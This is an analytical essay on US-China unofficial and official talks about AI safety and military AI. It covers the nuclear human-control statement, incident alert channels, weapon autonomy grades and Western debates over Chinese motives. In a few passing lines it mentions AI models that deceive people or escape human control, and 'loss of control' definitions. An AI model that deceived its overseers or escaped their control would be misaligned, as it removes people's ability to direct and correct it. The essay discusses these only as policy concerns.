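In her 2020 essay, Fu rejected a total ban on weapons that find and kill people on their own, because she thought countries would struggle to agree on one and the military use of AI was "all but inevitable". She preferred to apply existing international law, which requires an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep its use of force in proportion to the threat. She doubted the AI of the time could do this reliably, so she wanted human commanders to keep the initiative. Her position is practical, and it suits both militaries because neither has to give up a weapon it is developing.

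The teams also discussed "off-limits" targets. In his essay, Allen asks whether AI weapons need special limits on what they may attack, whether there should be "AI-free zones", and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Corrupted data could make a military system mistake civilian targets for military ones. Neither he nor Fu named a target. Xiao (2026) is more specific, but only about cyberattacks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she suggests that the two governments identify protected types of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

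The Chinese team also proposed five grades of weapon autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu argued that clear grades would make it easier to secure the role of humans. Governments could, for instance, require closer supervision at each higher grade, rather than apply the same rule to a drone that only steers itself and one that chooses whom to kill.

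Fu doesn't explain where one grade ends and the next begins, and outsiders could not see which grade a weapon belonged to. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, leads the American team. He writes in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by members of both teams, that it is extremely difficult even to tell drones or satellites that use AI from those that don't. A software update could also change a weapon's grade overnight. In 2024 Xiao and Zhu still listed a grading framework as something to explore.

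### Building on the nuclear statement

By spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

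The statement covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still detect what looks like a missile launch and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The readout also mentions no way to check whether either country complies.

In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao asks China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and to promote it together at the UN. He would also extend it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", leaving Track II talks to work out what those are. He wants experts to identify the dangers of AI at each step of nuclear decisions. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

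Sun argues that the two countries should start from what they have already agreed. A survey of specialists in US-China relations, reported in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, gives this some support. The specialists rated only two of twelve topics as having a better than even chance of productive official talks, and nuclear risk was one of them. The step-by-step review would add the most, because it would cover the warning and advice systems that the Lima statement leaves out. The extension to "other strategic systems" is impossible to judge until someone names those systems.

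Qi Haotian goes further and calls for "mutual no-first-use", a promise by both countries never to use nuclear weapons first. China has had such a policy since 1964 and the United States has never adopted one, so Washington would have to make almost all the concessions. Kahl proposes a narrower mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would bind both countries and ease some of Qi's worry that a weaker side could lose its ability to strike back.

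### Checking facts in a crisis

Qi also proposes a deliberately limited communication channel. Officials would use it to find out whether "a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to end a crisis or settle who was to blame. Each side would fill in a short template covering when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender was about the cause, any signs of a false signal, and what the sender had done to contain it. A government could send this before it knew all the facts, and without admitting fault.

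A government that had attacked on purpose could use the same template to report the attack as a malfunction, so the receiver would need some evidence of its own to compare with the message.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. In the American glossary, "loss of control" means that people are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) is similar, but it also covers terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American would normally call that misuse, since the AI is doing what its user wants. If a Chinese official reported such a case as a loss of control, the Americans might look for a runaway system.

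Dong Ting wants the existing crisis channels to give both governments a few hours to consult and verify before they respond politically to a major incident involving fake AI-generated videos or images. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Dong argues that on several later occasions the hotline gave leaders time to avoid irreversible decisions.

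Dong says that forensic checks on a video take days or weeks, and that a leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait. A pause of a few hours would therefore often end without proof. But the pause would let one government tell the other privately that it had not made the video, which may be enough to delay a protest or a retaliatory step. Dong also asks for common technical standards, so that each country can read the source labels the other's software attaches to AI-generated images.

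### Conditions for the talks themselves

Xiao's requests in her September 2026 article are more political. She asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and to stop presenting every AI development mainly as a matter of rivalry. She argues that experts already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political. She had similarly complained in the webinar that the talks with Brookings became harder as more sanctions came out.

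The request about sanctions is modest, because Washington could impose the same measures a month later. But Beijing could exploit it by proposing new dates for talks whenever it expected a measure it disliked.

Xiao also wants safe places for Chinese and American researchers to meet, online or in third countries. She asks that taking part in good faith not make later travel or academic exchanges harder for anyone, but does not say which government might do this. She notes that much of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act on it. If the experts stay away, officials will be negotiating about systems they don't fully understand.

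Unusually for a CISS scholar, Xiao also criticises Beijing. She writes that it "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the official dialogue, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics. The lack of a public agenda also makes it hard to tell which of the scholars' requests the Chinese government shares.

### The misidentified ship

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one scenario they discussed, in which a military AI system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship. The published summary leaves out the details, but a navy could fire on a cargo ship if, for example, the software labelled it a disguised warship and an officer accepted the label.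 The experts worried about poor training data and the lack of standard procedures for contacting other agencies and countries.

Fu's grades of weapon autonomy would probably not prevent this, because the software only gives advice and would rank low or fall outside the scale. A list of off-limits targets would not help either, because the officer believes the ship is a warship. Even a strict rule on human control could fail, because a person here confirms the target and authorises the strike, but is wrong about the ship. The Chinese glossary describes such control as a person confirming the target before a strike, and Kahl wants a human to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime.

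Participants in the European talks proposed two ideas that could save the ship. They wanted countries to deal first with technical problems such as biased algorithms, and to share information about them. A navy that had learned from another's mistakes might have found the gap in its training data before sending the system to sea. The participants also wanted to "appropriately slow down" AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. An officer with time to radio the ship or check another sensor might have noticed the error, although the delay would also give a real attacker extra minutes.

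The other measures would take effect only after the navy had fired. The navy's government could use Qi's channel to report a local fault before the ship's home country concluded that someone had ordered the attack. Officials would know whom to call if the emergency contact points Xiao proposes were in place. Dong's pause would help if faked footage of the sinking began to spread. The nuclear pledge would matter only if the crisis grew far beyond one ship, and Xiao's request about sanctions would make no difference.

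### Who benefits

A Chinese request probably serves both countries if American participants ask for the same thing. Qi's channel is one example, since Kahl also wants standard procedures for communicating when military AI has unintended effects. Kahl shares Dong's concern about fakes too, and proposes that the two governments agree on ways to verify text and voice messages between them. Both Kahl and Sun want advance notice of some military AI activities and reports afterwards, Kahl for exercises and Sun for deployments.

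Xiao's request about sanctions mainly serves China. In her article she describes Washington, not Beijing, as expanding sanctions and export controls, so Washington would have to do most of the waiting. Mutual no-first-use would also require much more of the United States than of China. So would one of Xiao's proposals in the publication led by Sisson, that the two countries define security "red lines" around areas too sensitive for cooperation and then avoid continually expanding them. She complains there that the United States has broadened its definition of national security. In the same publication, Sun applies the term "red lines" to military uses of AI that all major powers should give up, so an American who agreed to red lines in principle would need to clarify which kind.

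Requests that favour one side are not improper. Washington might accept a delay in sanctions in return for, for example, advance notice of Chinese drone exercises. That would be a trade, but Xiao presents the delay as a way to create the right atmosphere.

In the June collection, Sun advises the two countries to deepen their agreed principles on military AI "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Such caution also benefits Beijing in a less obvious way, since it protects whichever military wants to reveal less about its systems.

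### From the talks to government decisions

There is good evidence that officials hear about these talks. Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

The Lima statement is the strongest candidate. In the webinar, Kahl presented human control of nuclear launches as a point the two teams had agreed on, and said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. The order of events supports him. However, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that the White House was already interested in engaging China on AI in nuclear command before the two presidents met in November 2023. Another expert thought the idea so uncontroversial that "even the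 craziest dictator can probably agree".

Beijing was the harder side to persuade. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, reported that China resisted nuclear arms talks for months before Lima. CISS's reports may have helped change minds in Beijing, but neither Kahl nor Xiao and Zhu offer evidence that they did. The wording agreed in Lima more clearly suggests the influence of Chinese diplomats. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which closely follows the language of the Global AI Governance Initiative.

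The agreement on an AI alert channel is even harder to trace to Track II. Qi's proposal appeared in June 2026 and Xiao's article on 3 September, and Trump and Xi agreed on the channel later that month. But hotlines are an old idea, and the governments had already decided in May to open talks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A channel for exchanging warnings was one of the few measures that would not slow either country down, so officials could easily have settled on it without scholars' help.

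## How Western observers read Chinese motives

Western observers disagree about why China wants to talk about AI safety. Some think Beijing is after American technology, while others think it really fears what AI could do. A third group thinks China is talking to a rival it distrusts because they share a few interests. Critics of unofficial talks add that Chinese scholars cannot speak freely, or that the meetings are mainly for collecting information.

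Each explanation leads to different expectations about whom China sends to a meeting, what it asks for and what it will accept. Track II talks are too private for observers to check most of these expectations. Official talks leave a better public record, but they reveal the motives of the Chinese government, which Fu Ying and her colleagues may not fully share.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Americans came away disappointed. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the White House under Joe Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts to explain the gravest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives much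 the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

The two delegations were more alike than this suggests. China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator also took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Policy officials led the American team too. They were Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Americans discussed shared risks but also raised the possibility that China itself would misuse AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. A diplomat who heard that might well have answered with a complaint about chips.

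Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and says each side arrived with a different agenda. Singer agrees that the agendas differed. Geopolitechs adds that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel on security risks. If so, China's choice of diplomats doesn't prove bad faith.

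The Chinese delegation had a rare chance to discuss AI safety with the Americans and spent much of it on chip export controls. That choice suggests that Beijing cared a lot about getting the controls lifted, and poor preparation does not explain it.

### The talks since May 2026

Washington did more than Beijing to keep the talks from resuming. McGuire writes that China had long wanted a dialogue, and Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as cool towards one for most of its first year. Geopolitechs suggests that Claude Mythos changed minds. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, saying it had found unknown flaws in software and was too dangerous to release publicly. On 19 May, after the presidents met in Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).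 This sequence is evidence of new American fears but provides little evidence about Chinese motives, which may not have changed.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the first meeting could come within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026), but it took four months. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks did not cover controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

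China agreed within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi Jinping's state visit. The list also includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, so China gained something from the visit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still refers to "AI". Since the two governments' accounts differ even on terminology, a claim about a larger agreement deserves some caution if only one of them makes it.

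On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The two governments had also planned another session of their AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held one apart from the summit.

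### Does China want technology?

McGuire believes Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He puts China eight months behind the United States in AI and says it will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. A country that far behind has good reason to seek relief from chip controls wherever it can. McGuire also accuses Beijing of smuggling chips and copying American models, and thinks it worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous AI.

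McGuire supports this by noting that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. Leading PLA strategists have described such agreements as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some of them think Soviet concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

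China accepted the dialogue and the incident channel in September with chips off the agenda, and Xi met Trump in November just after the new restrictions. Xiao Qian of CISS had asked governments not to impose restrictions shortly before a meeting, which is almost exactly what Washington did. If McGuire is right, China should have lost interest in talks that offered no relief on chips. He could reply that the tariff cuts made the September package worth accepting, or that China expects to raise chips later.

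He also predicts that China will refuse any agreement that limits its own AI development. This is untested, because the 2026 agreements limit neither country's development and Washington was not offering such a limit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Since Trump had already ruled out binding rules, Xi could call for cooperation with little risk of having to accept them.

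McGuire also expected the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to remain unique, since neither military would willingly give up the benefits of AI anywhere else. The Shenzhen agreement probably doesn't contradict him, because neither country has given up much. Bessent first spoke of "any" military decisions and then only of "major" actions. An army could let AI choose every target and still comply if an officer approved the list.

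McGuire calls for "maximum pressure". He wants Washington to limit talks with Beijing to safety while closing every loophole in the chip controls, which he thinks could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then be frightened enough to accept limits on both countries' AI, and would keep its word because the United States could use its superior models to catch cheating. He rejects loosening the controls and hoping for good faith, and thinks it would be reckless to wait for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind.

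Other specialists disagree. Domino Theory reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group expects harsher controls to make technical talks harder, while Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider easing them in return for a safety pact. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, which is slight evidence against Triolo's prediction. However, outsiders cannot see whether either side now shares less.

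McGuire's plan works only if Beijing believes that a far stronger United States would still offer it a fair deal. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington negotiates when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. For them, a growing American lead would be a reason to hurry, since any bargain would only get worse.

### Fear and shared interests

Singer thinks Chinese concern about extreme risks has become real since 2024. His main evidence is that Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Such tests take skilled people and money to build, so they are better evidence of concern than speeches are.

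However, they are evidence about only one laboratory. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in Track II talks, reported in the same month that Chinese policymakers and companies were mainly concerned with problems they already had, including chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans in those talks wanted to discuss models that deceive people or escape control. Concern about extreme risks may therefore be growing faster among Chinese scientists than among the officials who decide what to offer Washington.

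If Singer is right, China should want to compare testing methods. Quartz reported in July that Beijing was seeking technical engagement "rather than political talks", the opposite of the approach Singer says it took in Geneva. The new dialogue is also meant to cover testing methods, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times. Trade negotiators handled the September talks for China, but the United States also sent its trade representative, so the choice of negotiators is weak evidence of how serious either country is.

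Singer rejects any deal in which Washington trades "chips for safety", and he doesn't want a broad truce in the AI competition. This is consistent, because a government that fears a danger for its own reasons needs no reward to discuss it. He would compare how each country uses "red teams", experts who try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix it. But he would not share the prompts that get models to reveal sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into them.

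The complaints in Geneva do not refute him, since a government can want more chips and also fear an AI disaster.

Hass and R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT, make an argument that depends less on Beijing's goodwill. Both have taken part in the Brookings talks with CISS. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman says the talks rest on "mutual interest", not trust. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to build biological weapons or hack power grids. Edelman also finds it significant that people in Beijing now say their government can't keep up with the technology.

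In July, Hass said the presidents had created an expectation of some progress by September, and some progress followed. But shared interest can explain almost any result, since any agreement can be attributed to overlapping interests and any disagreement to differing ones. Hass and Edelman partly avoid this problem by naming the likely subjects in advance, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. China's list of September results includes neither, referring only to "AI incidents" and "risks and benefits". Hass and Edelman also have a stake in the matter, having spent seven years on such talks.

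MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in the official talks, each country should explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then act for its own reasons rather than negotiate. They criticise McGuire for treating the talks like arms control. They see the nuclear statement as an example of their approach, with two governments jointly announcing what each had already decided. Cheating would be less of a worry because neither country would make promises, but the approach would not help much if one country released a model that the other considered dangerous.

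### Doubts about unofficial talks

Miles Yu, who directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, doubts that Chinese scholars can contribute anything of their own. He argues in The Washington Times (2026) that a scholar who challenges the Communist Party risks losing a career or facing prosecution, and concludes that "virtually all" academic exchanges merely import the party's views. Yu writes about Chinese scholars in general and does not mention CISS or talks on AI.

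Parts of the public record fit Yu's argument. CISS does commissioned work for ministries, and Fu Ying's essay reviews years of official policy without criticizing any of it. However, Xiao has complained in print that Beijing lacks a clear public agenda for the official dialogue, and Qi Haotian of Peking University has written that neither military is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. These departures from the official line are mild, and the party may tolerate them for that reason, but they are still more than one would expect from Yu's argument.

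The limits Yu describes change how Americans should interpret what their Chinese counterparts say. An American can suggest something the White House would oppose, but a Chinese colleague may first need to know that Beijing won't object. Silence from the Chinese team may therefore hide agreement, and a new Chinese proposal may have more official backing than an American one. Yu says the purpose of engagement should be to learn about China, and scholars who repeat official thinking can still help with that.

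Yu also warns that Western experts censor themselves to keep their visas and invitations. He would probably distrust Hass's claim that poor diplomacy was to blame for the outcome in Geneva. Hass's account can be checked against that of Singer, who thinks China came to Geneva to get controls lifted but also reports that the two sides expected different conversations.

Some Americans who attend such meetings accept that the meetings are also used to gather information. In May 2024, shortly after the Geneva talks, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quoted an unnamed former senior US official who was sure that every meeting included someone collecting information on the Americans. "That's okay," the official said. "We actually want to impart information." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said he understood the critics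 but went to every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

The article names neither the organiser nor the Chinese partner. According to the former official, AI was proposed as a subject for the series in about 2018, a year before CISS and Brookings first met, so the series is probably separate from the CISS-Brookings dialogue.

The former official also described an exercise in which a software error caused a weapon belonging to one of two imaginary countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", to kill a pilot from the other. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. The official thought this persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough. Anyone in the room who was reporting to Chinese intelligence would have spread that point further.

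The talks were not always so constructive. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant suggested that weapons needed to be only 75 percent safe, and asked whether the shortfall would mean "one dead American". The official thought this might have been a joke. It seems unlikely that a ministry approved the remark in advance.

The Americans gather information too. Before the talks in Thailand, they met Pentagon officials, and they planned to report back afterwards. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that official talks give Washington a useful view of China's advances and weaknesses. A wish to gather information may partly explain why both countries, not just China, take part.

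What each side gives away matters more. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) identify two dangers. Participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful AI. For example, some safety techniques use human ratings to make a model easier to steer, which also makes it more useful to an army. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's AI is, either on purpose to build trust or by accident while explaining where laboratories are investing. A rival could then attack any weakness it learned about.

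Guest and Williams recommend subjects that avoid both dangers, such as lessons from testing models before release, how a catastrophe could happen, and laws that have worked. A careful agenda can therefore limit what leaks through the discussion itself, but it can't protect a participant whom an intelligence service targets for attending. Guest and Williams deliberately leave that risk aside.

### The Chinese fear of containment

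Many Chinese analysts suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back, for reasons that Geopolitechs sets out. Washington calls China a strategic rival and restricts its access to chips, yet asks it to cooperate on making AI safe. A thorough safety test may require access to a model's training data, code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Some Chinese experts fear that American testers would use this access to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They also doubt that Congress or a future president would honour an agreement after China had made its concessions.

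Others ask why the United States, which has no federal law governing AI as a whole, should lead the discussion on safety. American participants reply that state laws and existing consumer rules already apply.

The Chinese sceptics could cite McGuire's essay as evidence, since he wants both a dialogue on safety and the widest possible American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington against using the talks to make China restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as a hidden attempt to weaken its companies. They note that Washington places no such restrictions on American open models.

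The official talks so far give little support to the fear that Washington wants them mainly as a tool of containment. The dialogue and the incident channel do not slow Chinese AI, and Washington can tighten chip controls without China's agreement. There is more reason to fear what may come next. Geopolitechs notes that if Washington made its own companies wait for safety reviews, it would probably press China to do the same so that Chinese companies could not catch up in the meantime. Such a rule would slow both countries but preserve the American lead.

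Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent believes China is talking because the United States is ahead, Domino Theory reported. Both accounts flatter the people who give them, and neither comes with much evidence.

The fear of containment also weakens the argument McGuire bases on the PLA strategists. China's behaviour in Geneva fits a government that wants American technology, but it also fits one that thinks the talks are a trap. Either would complain about chips, refuse inspections and avoid limits on its AI.

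### What would tell the explanations apart

Some future events would be more revealing than anything in the talks so far:

- **A Chinese walkout over chips.** If Beijing suspended the dialogue after new controls, McGuire's explanation would look much stronger. It did not do so in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
- **What Chinese experts bring.** Sending engineers fits both Singer's account and a plan to gather information. Engineers who presented their own laboratories' test results, including embarrassing ones, would support Singer. If they only asked questions, the suspicion of collecting would grow.
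- **An honest report of a Chinese accident.** If Beijing used the new channel to report a failure that Washington had not noticed, the likeliest reason would be a shared interest in avoiding a crisis. It would gain no technology by doing so.
- **A costly decision at home.** China could hold back a powerful open-source model because it was dangerous, without asking for anything in return. This would be the best evidence that its concern is real, because Chinese companies would lose users to their rivals.

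If China refused to let Americans inspect its most advanced models, Western observers could not infer its motives from the refusal. A government with something to hide would refuse, but so would one that feared spies, and Washington would probably not open its own companies' models to Chinese inspectors.
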